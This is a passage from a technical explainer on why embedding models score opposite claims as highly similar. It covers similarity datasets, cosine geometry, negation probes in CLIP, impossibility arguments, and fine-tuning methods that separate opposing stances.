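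*Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main sources of training pairs and argues that nearly all of them reward shared words, literal equivalence or a shared topic. Search data dominates large-scale training. The table shows how each source would treat an opposite claim.

| Source | What counts as a match | What happens to the opposite claim |
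|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled text | The same text, encoded twice with small random changes | It appears only by chance |
| Search data | A query and a relevant passage | It may count as a match itself |
| Similarity ratings | Two sentences, with a target score from human raters | It gets whatever score the raters chose |
| Natural language inference | A sentence and another that it entails | It can serve as a hard negative |

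Sun and colleagues compared embedding models with a baseline that represents a text only by the tokens it contains. On P-Stance, a set of political tweets labeled for stance, the baseline scored 73.4%. Eight smaller embedding models scored between 72.9% and 76.7%, so their training added at most about three points over the baseline. The best larger model, from OpenAI, reached 83.7%. Training on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't rule out learning about stance, although Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the larger models' success on such tasks comes from recurring surface cues.

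### How people rated contradictory sentences

Of these sources, only similarity ratings give a target for how close two sentences should be. The best known are the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) datasets, where raters use a scale from 0 ("on different topics") to 5 ("completely equivalent"). A score of 1 means the sentences are not equivalent but share a topic, and 2 means they also share some details. Both descriptions fit "Coffee raises blood pressure" and its denial, so a rater who follows them would score the pair well below a paraphrase but above two unrelated sentences. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) argues that these two levels mix relatedness into what is supposed to be a similarity scale.

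There is little direct evidence on how STS raters treated opposites. Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022) write in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* that STS gives negation and antonyms low scores, but none of the 62 STS pairs in their sample tests either. The closest are 20 pairs in which one word replaces another from the same category, as "cat" might replace "dog". These pairs averaged 0.28 after scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

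The SICK dataset has much more evidence because its creators deliberately included opposites. They rewrote captions of photos and videos, for example by adding a negation, then asked ten people to rate how related each pair was from 1 to 5. According to *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge* (2019), the raters saw examples of related and unrelated pairs but no description of what each score meant. They therefore had to decide for themselves how much a contradiction should affect the score.

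Most annotators gave opposite meanings little weight when they rated sentence pairs. Zeidler and colleagues found that rescaled ratings in the SICK dataset averaged 0.60 for pairs differing by a negation, 0.61 for pairs differing by an antonym, and 0.94 for pairs differing only by a near-synonym. One pair, in which a young man talks to a leaf in one sentence and an old man does in the other, scored 3.9 out of 5.

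*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) gives the ratings for the whole dataset, split by inference label. The shares below combine the training and test sets.

| Average rating | Contradiction (1,424 pairs) | Neutral (5,595 pairs) | Entailment (2,821 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0% | 16% | under 1% |
| 2 to 3 | 8% | 22% | under 1% |
| 3 to 4 | 70% | 49% | 5% |
| 4 to 5 | 22% | 12% | 95% |

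No contradictory pair fell in the lowest range of ratings, and contradictions were more likely than neutral pairs to fall in the highest. A model trained on these ratings would place a claim and its denial fairly close together, but it would still place paraphrases closer, since almost all the entailed sentences scored above 4. The ratings can therefore explain why opposites are near each other, but not why a denial often scores higher than a rewording.

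That error persists partly because of how benchmarks use the ratings. Developers usually report how well a model's cosine similarities correlate with the human scores across a whole dataset. Contradictions make up about 14% of SICK, and Marelli and colleagues note that negation and similar phenomena are infrequent in STS, so a model can misplace such pairs and still correlate well. In the 2014 competition on SICK, a baseline that measured only word overlap reached a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the best entry. Sun and colleagues describe STS data as too small and narrow to train a general model well, so today it probably affects which models developers release more than how they train them.

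### Contradictions as hard negatives

One solution is to train on natural language inference data, which includes sentence pairs that people have labeled as contradictions. The supervised version of SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) does this. Each training example consists of a sentence, a second sentence that it entails and a third that contradicts it. The entailed sentence is the match, and the contradiction joins the negatives in the InfoNCE sum, as in the coffee example where the loss was 0.51. Several later embedding models have adopted the same approach.

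Training on inference data does help, as Vahtola and colleagues' SemAntoNeg results showed, but those results cover inference training as a whole and don't show how much of the gain comes from using contradictions as negatives. Of the seven models Mahajan and colleagues tested, only SimCSE moved a sentence's embedding further for a negation than for a paraphrase. This is weak evidence that using contradictions as negatives helps, because the difference was only about half a degree and SimCSE also has an unsupervised version that is trained without contradictions.

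Training on inference data helps much less when opposing texts share most of their words. Sun and colleagues list E5 among the models trained on such data, but e5-large scored well below chance on Blair and colleagues' hard triplets.

The content of the contradictions may be part of the reason. A typical inference example describes an everyday scene, such as a boy jumping on a skateboard, and a contradiction might say that the boy is asleep in bed. The sentences describe different activities, so a model can separate them by vocabulary alone and learn little about opposing opinions on the same policy.

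Contradictions that share the original sentence's words can give a model a different shortcut. On SICK, one team detected 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. A model trained on data with this pattern can reduce its loss by moving any sentence with "not" away from the same sentence without it. That would help separate "guilty" from "not guilty", but it would also wrongly separate "guilty" from "not innocent".

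The loss also becomes very small long before opposites are far apart. In the coffee example, suppose training lowers the opposing passage's similarity from 0.78 to 0.60 and leaves the right passage at 0.80. The loss falls from 0.51 to about 0.02, so the example has little further effect on training, yet the opposing passage is still far closer to the query than the passage about volcanoes. InfoNCE is low whenever the right passage scores clearly higher than the other candidates. It doesn't require opposites to have a low or negative similarity, so a user who applies a fixed threshold of 0.5 would still accept both passages.

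### A correct answer to a different question

One defence of embedding models is that their scores are correct, but users use them to measure the wrong thing. Training rewards relevance, and a denial is relevant to the claim it denies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, that surface meaning is enough for search and clustering and that large language models should handle anything that needs interpretation.

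This defence explains why opposite claims are close, but not why a denial scores closer to a claim than a rewording does. The denial and the rewording are equally relevant, so a pure measure of relevance should give them about the same score. Shared wording better explains why the denial comes first. It is also unclear whether cosine similarity measures any one thing well. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity, as between coffee and beer, from relatedness, as between coffee and a mug. The paper compares human ratings of 659 word pairs with cosine scores from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The rank correlation was 0.35 for similarity and 0.18 for relatedness, where 1 would mean the same order. Single words are a hard test for a model designed for longer texts, but these correlations don't suggest that cosine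 similarity measures either property precisely.

The stronger objection is that developers and benchmarks encourage people to treat the cosine score as a measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers say embeddings capture semantic similarity, and they compare models using the semantic textual similarity (STS) scale, whose highest rating means "completely equivalent". A user who reads a cosine of 0.95 as meaning that two sentences say the same thing is following that scale.

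How much this matters depends on what happens after the comparison. Sun and colleagues warn that if embeddings lose a text's stance, later parts of a system may never receive the relevant evidence. For opposite claims, this risk is smaller than it sounds, because a search that confuses the two sides will usually retrieve both, and a second model can tell them apart if the list of results is long enough.

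Other systems act on the score directly. To save money, a chatbot might store its answers and reuse one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. "Which painkillers are safe during pregnancy?" and "Which painkillers are not safe during pregnancy?" are about the same topic and share almost every word. If their similarity passes the threshold, someone who asks which painkillers are not safe gets the stored list of safe ones.

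## Where the difference between opposite claims sits in the vector

A claim's denial can score as more similar to it than a rewording does, even when the vectors reflect both positions correctly, as in the example with two coordinates. Whether this happens in a real model depends on how much of each vector's length comes from stance and how much from wording.

### Splitting the score

Blair and colleagues assume that, for a given topic, a few directions in the embedding space carry a text's stance and values, and all the other directions carry its subject, vocabulary and style. Each embedding is then the sum of two vectors at right angles, a stance component s and a nuisance component n. The second is called a nuisance because it does not help to tell the sides apart, though a search for texts on a subject depends on it.

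When every embedding has length 1, the cosine of two embeddings is their dot product. For an original text a and another text x,

cos(a, x) = (sₐ + nₐ) · (sₓ + nₓ) = sₐ · sₓ + nₐ · nₓ

Multiplying out gives four products, but sₐ · nₓ and nₐ · sₓ are zero because the components lie at right angles. To see which of two texts is closer to the original, subtract one cosine from the other. If p agrees with the original and o opposes it,

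cos(a, p) − cos(a, o) = sₐ · (sₚ − sₒ) + nₐ · (nₚ − nₒ)

The model ranks the two texts correctly when this sum is positive. Cosine gives both terms a weight of 1, so a 0.1 advantage in wording for one text cancels a 0.1 advantage in stance for the other. But if subject and wording make up most of a vector's length, and wording varies a lot from text to text, the wording term will usually be larger and so have more influence on the ranking.

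Finding the stance directions requires data about which texts agree, because the formula does not specify them. The directions may also differ between topics.

### When the opponent wins

Suppose an embedding's squared length of 1 is made up of 0.6 for topic, 0.3 for wording and 0.1 for stance. These numbers are invented. Squared lengths are a convenient unit because they add up to a text's cosine with itself. If another text matches one of these parts exactly, that part adds its full share to the cosine between the two texts. It adds zero if the texts have nothing in common in that part, and its share is subtracted if the other text reverses it.

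| Text compared with the original | Topic | Wording | Stance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, opposite side | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Different wording, same side | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Different wording, opposite side | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent who copies the wording ranks first, even though the stance column is correct in every row. If T, W and S are the topic, wording and stance shares, this opponent scores T + W − S and the ally with new wording scores T + S. T appears in both scores, so the opponent ranks higher whenever W is greater than 2S. The factor of two arises because stance adds S to the ally's score and subtracts S from the opponent's.

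Few real pairs are this extreme. The number f measures how much more wording the opponent shares than the ally does, and it equals 1 when the opponent shares all of the wording and the ally shares none. Cosine ranks the opponent first when fW is greater than 2S. In ordinary discussion, allies tend to share vocabulary, so f may be close to zero or negative, in which case cosine will rank the ally first. In the hard triplets, f is closer to 1.

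In the triplet about religion and politics, Sentence-T5-XL scored the opposing text at 0.87 and the agreeing text at 0.82. If the opposing text had kept all the original wording, the agreeing text had kept none, and both had full-strength stances, these scores would imply a stance share of 0.065, a wording share of 0.18 and a topic share of 0.755. The wording share would then exceed twice the stance share by 0.05, the gap between the two scores. The actual texts only roughly fit these conditions, since the opposing one changes "legal" to "illegal" and the agreeing one still mentions freedom and religion. Still, the calculation shows that the ranking can be wrong even when the stance share is several per cent.

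### Why opposites are not at −1

A claim and its denial do not reach the lowest possible cosine similarity, −1, because that would require one vector to reverse the other completely, including the parts that reflect topic and wording. A text that only changes sides keeps those parts, so its similarity to the original cannot fall below 1 − 2S, where S is the stance share. If S is 0.1, the minimum is 0.8. A model could reach −1 only if its vectors contained only stance, and such vectors would be useless for finding texts on a subject.

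Geometry also limits how far apart several rival claims can be. Suppose M vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with each other. The squared length of their sum is M + M(M − 1)c. Since a squared length cannot be negative, c must be at least −1/(M − 1). The minimum is −1 for two claims, −0.5 for "Crime rose", "Crime fell" and "Crime stayed level", and −0.1 for eleven competing estimates of the crime rate. When there are many incompatible claims, even a model that spread them as widely as possible would give a pair of them about the same score as two unrelated texts.

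An accurate representation does not need negative scores either. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) defines the similarity of two arguments by the number of premises they share and the number of logical consequences their conclusions share. It proves that this similarity equals the dot product of two vectors, and that two arguments get the same vector only if they are logically equivalent. But under this definition, a simple statement and its negation have no consequences in common, so two arguments with opposite conclusions and different premises score 0, as do two arguments about unrelated subjects. The score does not distinguish opposition from irrelevance, even though the vectors contain all the logical information.

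### Raw scores need a baseline

Many models give unrelated texts scores well above 0 because their embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. If the embeddings pointed in random directions, unrelated texts would score about 0, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. The E5 models' scores of more than 0.6 for almost unrelated sentences correspond to angles of less than 53 degrees. Anisotropy also affects CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and matching captions close together in one space. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found CLIP's embeddings highly anisotropic even among images alone or texts alone.

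A simple model of the cone is that every embedding contains the same vector, with squared length b. Two unrelated texts then score b instead of 0. If the remaining parts of two embeddings have cosine r, the raw score is

c = b + (1 − b)r

and the corrected score is r = (c − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.6, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a raw score of 0.7 becomes only 0.25. In a model with a baseline of zero, 0.7 stays 0.7.

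Anisotropy explains why opposite claims score so high and why a fixed threshold fails when someone switches models, but not why a denial outranks a paraphrase. In this simple model, the common vector adds the same amount to every pair, so it cancels when we compare two scores, just as the topic share did. If 0.4 of the 0.6 topic share in the earlier example were common to all texts, the corrected scores would be 0.67 for the opponent and 0.5 for the ally, in the same order as before. In real models, the common part is larger in some texts than in others, so removing it can change some rankings, but there is no reason to expect those changes to favour allies.

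Developers seldom supply a baseline because, as *NSFL* (2026) points out, they optimize search embeddings for ranking, not for scores that work as probabilities. Users can estimate one from labeled examples. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared photos with the name of an object and took as the baseline the cosine that best separated photos with the object from photos without it. The baseline was 0.22 for CLIP and 0.05 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. A score of 0.15 for "a dog" would thus be evidence against a dog in CLIP but for one in SigLIP 2. About 50 labeled images were enough to find CLIP's baseline.

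### Is polarity outweighed or missing?

The vectors of a claim and its denial nearly always differ a little. Another program can use this difference only if it is consistent, which researchers usually test by training a probe on the vectors.

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for polarity one coordinate at a time. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 pairs of short sentences for each of several properties. The negation pairs differ by a "not", as in "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", while another set uses opposite words, as in "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam". Karwa and Singh embedded the sentences by averaging the final token vectors of three models, then ranked the coordinates by how clearly each one separated the two halves of the pairs.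 They trained a linear classifier on the top-ranked coordinates to predict which half a sentence came from, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Opposite word | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Synonym | 70% | 63% | 53% |
| Unrelated sentences | 50% | 57% | 54% |

The results show that "not" leaves a clear trace after averaging, at least in short sentences, but not that the vector indicates what the sentence denies. The classifier only had to separate affirmative sentences from negated ones, and a program that searched for the word "not" would do this just as well. For the pairs with opposite words, the classifier could have learned that words such as "failed" have a negative tone. A harder test would include sentences such as "We must not repeal the carbon tax", which contains "not" but supports the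 tax.

### The "not" direction in CLIP

Image-text models allow a more direct test, because a photo either contains an object or does not. For many everyday objects, Alshehri and colleagues subtracted CLIP's embedding of the object's name, such as "cat", from its embedding of "not cat". The difference had an average length of 0.31, which means the two phrases had a cosine of about 0.95. The differences for separate objects also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, where random directions would give about 0. When they ranked photos by this difference alone, a photo without the object came above a photo with it 70% of the time.

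This trace has almost no effect on CLIP's ordinary scores. The rankings of photos for pairs of queries such as "a cat" and "no cat" had a correlation of 0.94. For the "no" queries, a photo without the object outscored a photo with it only 11% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues found that scores for queries naming two objects behave roughly like an average of the scores for each object. For "neither A nor B", photos with neither object never had the highest average score for any pair they tried.

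Alshehri and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes negation but that its scoring fails to apply it. Their own checks support a weaker conclusion. The difference between one vector of length 1 and another always points partly away from the starting vector, so adding almost any word to "cat" would produce a difference that points partly away from cats. Some of the 70% may come from this effect rather than from negation.

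A cleaner test removed the part of the "not" embedding that lies along the object's own embedding. The remainder ranked photos correctly about 65% of the time, only 1.2 standard deviations above the average for random directions. When the researchers used the remainder for one object to rank photos of another, accuracy fell to 51%. If CLIP had one direction that meant "absent" for every object, this swap should have made little difference. The part that the objects share may therefore mainly mark the presence of a negation word, while the useful part is specific to each object.

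Increasing the weight of the remainder raised the share of correct rankings for negated objects from 12% to about 66%, so negation had been outweighed in the scoring. But CLIP ranks photos correctly 88% of the time when the query simply names an object, which suggests that some information about negation is also missing or too weak to use. For "neither A nor B", the remainder gave higher scores to photos containing the objects, so increasing its weight could not help.

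In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues plotted CLIP's caption embeddings along the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and affirmative and negated captions overlapped. This does not rule out a "not" direction, because such a plot shows only the largest components. If negation is a small component, the captions will overlap even when a probe can separate them.

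The same plots show why a strong negation signal is not enough for search. In ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, all the negated captions were in almost the same place, whatever object they mentioned. A probe could probably detect negation very well from ConCLIP's vectors, but a search engine could not use them to tell "no dog" from "no bicycle".

### Reading stance from fixed vectors

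For opinions, the best evidence that embeddings contain stance but other information outweighs it comes from Blair and colleagues. They left the sentence-T5-XL embeddings unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a linear map for each topic. Distances between the mapped vectors gave the right answer on 81.1% of the hard triplets, none of which had been used to fit the map, compared with 48.3% for ordinary cosine similarity. In the triplet about religion and politics, the opposing text scored −0.74 after mapping and the agreeing text scored 0.99.

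This is stronger evidence than a probe that detects "not", because shared wording points to the wrong answer in a hard triplet. A nonlinear map scored only 66.5%. Blair and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, so there is no sign that the vectors hold stance in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

Each map applies to one topic and may have learned which expressions mark the two sides of that debate, so the result does not show that a single stance direction exists for all topics. The result also covers only one model, which did best on the hard triplets before any mapping. The vectors of weaker models such as BGE-large may contain less information about stance.

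### Can one score serve both purposes?

Some researchers argue that reweighting cannot solve the problem because similarity is the wrong relation for finding contradictions. *SparseCL* (2024) bases its method on a case in which two texts each contradict a third but not each other.

1. Closeness carries over from pair to pair. Two texts that are both very close to a third cannot be far from each other.
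2. Contradiction does not carry over. "Coffee has no effect on blood pressure" and "Blood pressure stays the same after coffee" both contradict "Coffee raises blood pressure", but they agree with each other.
3. A high cosine therefore cannot mean that two texts contradict each other. If it did, the two texts that deny the effect would count as contradicting each other as well.
4. A topic search needs a claim and its denial close together, while a search for agreement needs them apart. One score cannot do both.

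Step 1 is weaker than it looks, because the minimum we used for the two coffee passages, 2c² − 1, drops quickly. It is 0.28 when both cosines are 0.8 and just below zero when they are 0.7. At moderate scores, we can infer almost nothing about how close two texts are to each other from their closeness to the same text. The symmetry of cosine is not a problem here, because contradiction is symmetric too.

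Step 4 does not follow, because the two searches can use different cut-offs. Suppose a model has shares of 0.6 for topic, 0.15 for wording and 0.25 for stance. A text with the same stance in new wording scores 0.85, one with the opposite stance in the same wording scores 0.5, one with the opposite stance in new wording scores 0.35, and an unrelated text scores 0. A topic search could accept everything above 0.3, and a search for agreement everything above 0.7. The topic search would then find texts with either stance. It would list those with the same stance first, which is a drawback for anyone who wants balanced results.

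Step 3 is sound, and it matters to a fact-checker who wants contradicting evidence at the top of the list. If a text gets the same vector whether it is a query or a document, ranking by ordinary cosine always puts the claim itself first, followed by texts with nearly the same vector. No choice of embeddings can make this ranking put contradictions first.

### Changing the query or the measure

Adding an instruction to the query avoids this restriction. The instruction changes only the query's vector, so a claim no longer has to be its own nearest neighbour. Ideally, "Find statements rejecting" would reverse the query's stance component and leave its topic component unchanged. With the first set of shares, and ignoring wording, opposing statements would score 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and agreeing statements 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

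Tests by Sparacino and colleagues showed that present models do this only weakly. Reversing stance would also not be enough without reducing the influence of wording. An ally who copied the claim's wording would score 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, higher than the 0.7 for an opponent who used new wording.

A different measure can produce the same reversal without changing any vectors. Blair and colleagues analyse a family of scores that weight the stance and nuisance components separately. A score of this kind could add the topic product and subtract the stance product. Two texts that deny a claim would then each score 0.7 with the claim but only 0.5 with each other, so two texts that score high with the same claim need not score as high with each other. The argument about contradiction therefore rules out cosine for this purpose, but not every score computed from the same vectors.

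*SparseCL* uses another measure, which looks at how the difference between two vectors is distributed over the coordinates. As *MOLDCAST* (2026) explains, the idea is that a paraphrase changes many coordinates slightly, while a contradiction changes a few of them strongly. The measure, Hoyer sparsity, is 1 when the whole difference lies in one coordinate and 0 when it is spread evenly. For a difference z in d dimensions, it is

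H(z) = (√d − ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length.

*SparseCL* illustrates this with three vectors. In 100 dimensions, they could be A = (1, 0, 0, …, 0), B = (1, 0, 0.005, …, 0.005) and C = (0, 1, 0, …, 0). A and B represent texts that agree, and C represents a text that contradicts both. We can add a vector D for an unrelated text, with 0 in the first two coordinates and about 0.101 in each of the other 98.

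| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Hoyer sparsity of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Agree | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| A and C | Contradict | 0 | 0.95 |
| B and C | Contradict | 0 | 0.92 |
| A and D | Unrelated | 0 | 0.25 |

Cosine also separates A and B from C in this example, but it gives the contradicting text and the unrelated text the same score, whereas the sparsity measure gives them different scores. The example shows that suitable vectors could exist. It doesn't show that ordinary embeddings have this structure, and *SparseCL* trains a second encoder to produce it.

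Any fixed measure still gives each pair of texts only one number, which is not enough to compare the two critics of the emissions bill. The user has to specify the target, either in an instruction or by choosing weights for that topic.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two papers on image-text models argue that negation cannot work in an embedding space like CLIP's, however well developers train the model. Their arguments rely on general facts about vectors, so they would also apply to text embeddings.

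Kang and colleagues consider a simplified world of M concepts that exclude each other, such as "chair" and "penguin", with one image and one phrase for each. Every embedding has length 1, and cosine is the only score. They set three requirements for negation:

- The phrase "not x" must be less similar to "x" than to any other text.
- An image of x must be less similar to "not x" than to any other text.
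- "Not x" and "not y" must be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, because many images fit both negations and no image in this world fits both concepts.

They then place the concepts at equal distances, so that every pair has a cosine of −1/(M − 1) and the vectors add up to zero. For "not x", they choose the position that maximizes its total similarity to the other concepts minus its similarity to x. Because the vectors add up to zero, the best position is exactly −x. But the cosine of −x and −y is the same as the cosine of x and y, so the third requirement fails.

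The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the rule for placing "not x". The requirements only set which cosines must be higher than others, so "not x" does not have to lie at −x. Suppose the space has one more direction, e, at right angles to all the concepts, and place "not x" at 0.8e − 0.6x. With three concepts, the cosines are as follows.

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| "x" and "not x" | −0.6 |
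| "x" and "y" | −0.5 |
| "y" and "not x" | 0.3 |
| "not x" and "not y" | 0.46 |

This arrangement meets all three requirements. The extra direction marks negation, and the rest of the vector shows what the phrase negates. The proof therefore rules out one way of placing negations, not every space that uses cosine similarity. Kang and colleagues say that CLIP would still lack the desired properties after retraining or fine-tuning, but their proof does not establish this for negation.

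*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) starts from the variety of things that are not cats. Suppose the vector for "not a cat" has a cosine of at least k with each of m image vectors, where all the vectors have length 1 and the image vectors are at right angles to each other. The m cosines then add up to at least mk. Their total cannot exceed the length of the sum of the image vectors, which is √m, so k is at most 1/√m. With 100 such images, at least one must have a cosine of 0.1 or less with "not a cat", and this limit approaches zero as the number of images grows.

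From this they conclude that no single vector can score all non-cat images above all cat images by a fixed margin. That conclusion follows only if the cutoff between the two groups is zero or higher. Suppose cat images have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the "cat" vector and other images have a cosine of 0. Against the exact reverse of that vector, cat images score −0.5 or less and other images still score 0, so a cutoff of −0.25 separates them.

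The proof establishes a narrower claim, that "not a cat" cannot be strongly similar to everything it describes. A search for photos without cats could still work, because it only needs to rank those photos above photos with cats. Choosing between captions is harder because, for a photo of a dog, "a dog" can score far above "not a cat" although both are true. A program that compares the two captions would need a separate baseline for negations.

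Both arguments also rely on each text being a single point. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) instead represents each text as a subspace, meaning all the combinations of several vectors. Negation then has a natural definition, the set of all directions at right angles to that subspace. The paper tests this on 600 pairs of a premise and a combined hypothesis, such as one statement and the negation of another. The score is the chance that a model ranks an entailed hypothesis above a contradicted one, so guessing gives 50%. When the hypothesis contained a negation, subspaces scored above 90% and ordinary vectors scored 49% to 69%. Ordinary vectors scored 83% to 91% when the hypothesis joined two statements with "and". The vector models represented negation by subtracting the negated statement's vector, so their low scores show that subtraction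 represents "not" poorly. They don't show whether a model trained to place negations elsewhere could do better.

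## Changing embeddings so that they separate opposing claims

A little extra training can make an embedding model much better at separating opposing claims. In one experiment, it cut the share of search results on the wrong side of a debate from 39.7% to 2%. But retrained models often become worse at finding texts on the right subject. Another approach changes only how a program compares the vectors, so the same vectors still work for ordinary searches. But this approach needs labeled examples, sometimes for every new topic.

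### Training on negated sentences

One repair is to train a model on many sentences paired with their negations so that it pushes the embeddings in each pair apart. Anschütz and colleagues did this in 2023 with NegMPNet. They started with all-mpnet-base, which does badly on the hard triplets, and trained it further on about 80,000 sentence pairs from datasets about negation. They produced negations with a rule-based program that negates a sentence's main verb or removes an existing negation.

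In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started from the same model but used more varied negations. They had GPT-3.5 negate each sentence in four ways. For example, it could negate a sentence about a plane in flight by writing that the plane "is not flying", that there is "no" plane, or that the plane is "non-flying" or "grounded".

GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, adding uncertainty with words such as "reportedly". Truong and colleagues assume that a hedged sentence is closer in meaning to the original than a negated one, so they used the hedged version as the match and the negation as the hard negative. This gave 248,000 training examples from 31,000 sentences. Some hedges contain "not", as in "not entirely clear", so the model cannot tell matches from negations just by pushing away every text with that word.

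The resulting model, HedgeMPNet, gives more sensible scores to sentences about global warming.

| Meaning of the sentence compared with "Global warming is real" | all-mpnet-base | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The next table compares the models on two negation tests and on ordinary tasks. Each NevIR item pairs two near-identical passages with two opposite queries, and a model must rank the passages correctly for both queries. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always ranks the same passage first scores zero. ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's films other than a named one.

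| Test | all-mpnet-base | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25%) | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (chance 50%) | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary search | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

HedgeMPNet does far better than the original model on NevIR but still fails most of the items. NegMPNet also improves on NevIR but gets much worse on ExcluIR, so training on negation does not necessarily help with exclusions such as "apart from".

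HedgeMPNet's average score on general tasks fell by less than two points, and Truong and colleagues describe its general performance as competitive. However, a gain in classification partly offset larger losses in search and clustering, two of the main uses of embeddings, which each fell by about seven points. Training on more examples raised the negation scores but lowered the general ones.

These models learn negation, which is only one way to oppose a claim. In 2024, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil trained a stance-aware sentence transformer to separate opposing opinions, such as loving and hating pineapple on pizza. Blair and colleagues later tested it on their natural triplets, where it scored 58.5%, compared with 57.8% for all-mpnet-base. Its scores ranged from 68% on a debate about Seattle's minimum wage, which had only 13 participants, to 36% on a survey about how far chatbots should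 adapt to their users. It may have scored low on the chatbot survey because the survey didn't have two clear sides.

### Training on the search task itself

Sparacino and colleagues trained models to follow instructions such as "Find evidence refuting". Each of the 31,800 examples, drawn from 283 claims, paired an instruction and a claim with an argument on the requested side. The hard negative was an argument from the other side of the same claim. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

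They then tested the models on 71 new claims, using instructions that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Wrong side, untuned | Wrong side, tuned | Right side, untuned | Right side, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 38.1% | 8.8% | 41.9% | 82.2% |
| Instructor-XL | 45.9% | 9.4% | 53.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 2.0% | 59.7% | 95.0% |

Tuning made the models much more sensitive to the stance word in the instruction. Deleting that word from the query raised the tuned Qwen model's scores for wrong-side arguments by an average of 0.238 and lowered its scores for right-side arguments by 0.199. In the untuned model, the changes were 0.036 and 0.008.

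The test may have been easier than it looks, because the wording of some arguments makes their side explicit. Sparacino and colleagues print twelve arguments about whether Shakespeare wrote his plays, and eleven of them begin with "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because". If the rest of the collection is similar, a model could learn to match "refuting" with "false" without working out what the reasons support. People rarely write newspaper articles or online comments this way, so the error rate on ordinary text could be well above 2%.

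### Topical collapse

After tuning, more results matched the requested stance but concerned a different claim, a side effect Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. For example, a search for arguments against Shakespeare's authorship might return an argument against something else. The effect was much larger on other test sets. On 150 claims with arguments written by GPT-5, the share of such results from Qwen rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

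They blame the choice of hard negatives. In every training example, the right argument and its hard negative concerned the same claim, so the model could not use the topic to tell them apart and could improve on that comparison only by relying more on stance. The other examples in the batch supplied arguments about different claims, but each batch held only eight examples, and most of those arguments were probably easy to reject. If so, they had little effect on the loss, like the volcano passage in the coffee example.

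The problem was worse on material unlike the training data. The table shows Qwen's results before and after tuning. The last column includes all arguments about other claims, whatever their stance.

| Test set | Right side | Wrong side | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 claims, arguments by GPT-5 | 62.8% → 84.9% | 28.9% → 1.5% | 8.3% → 13.6% |
| 750 general claims | 62.8% → 82.4% | 33.5% → 3.9% | 3.7% → 13.7% |
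| 1,746 real-world fact-checking claims | 53.1% → 65.0% | 33.0% → 3.0% | 14.0% → 32.0% |
| 14 claims about treating brain tumors | 66.6% → 63.9% | 19.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 32.4% |

On the brain tumor claims, tuning replaced one kind of error with another, with no overall gain. That set is too small to show that tuning made the search worse. On the much larger fact-checking set, almost a third of the tuned model's results were about the wrong claim.

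### Putting the topic back

To counter topical collapse, Sparacino and colleagues built a mixed training set of the same size. In a third of its examples, the negative was still an opposing argument about the same claim. In another third, the negative was an argument with the requested stance but about a different claim, and in the rest it matched neither the claim nor the stance.

The researchers also made a version with synthetic hard negatives. Natural arguments on opposite sides share few words, so a model might tell them apart by vocabulary. To prevent this, they replaced half of the opposing arguments with ones that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote by reversing the stance of an existing argument. This raised the average word overlap from 9% to 59%.

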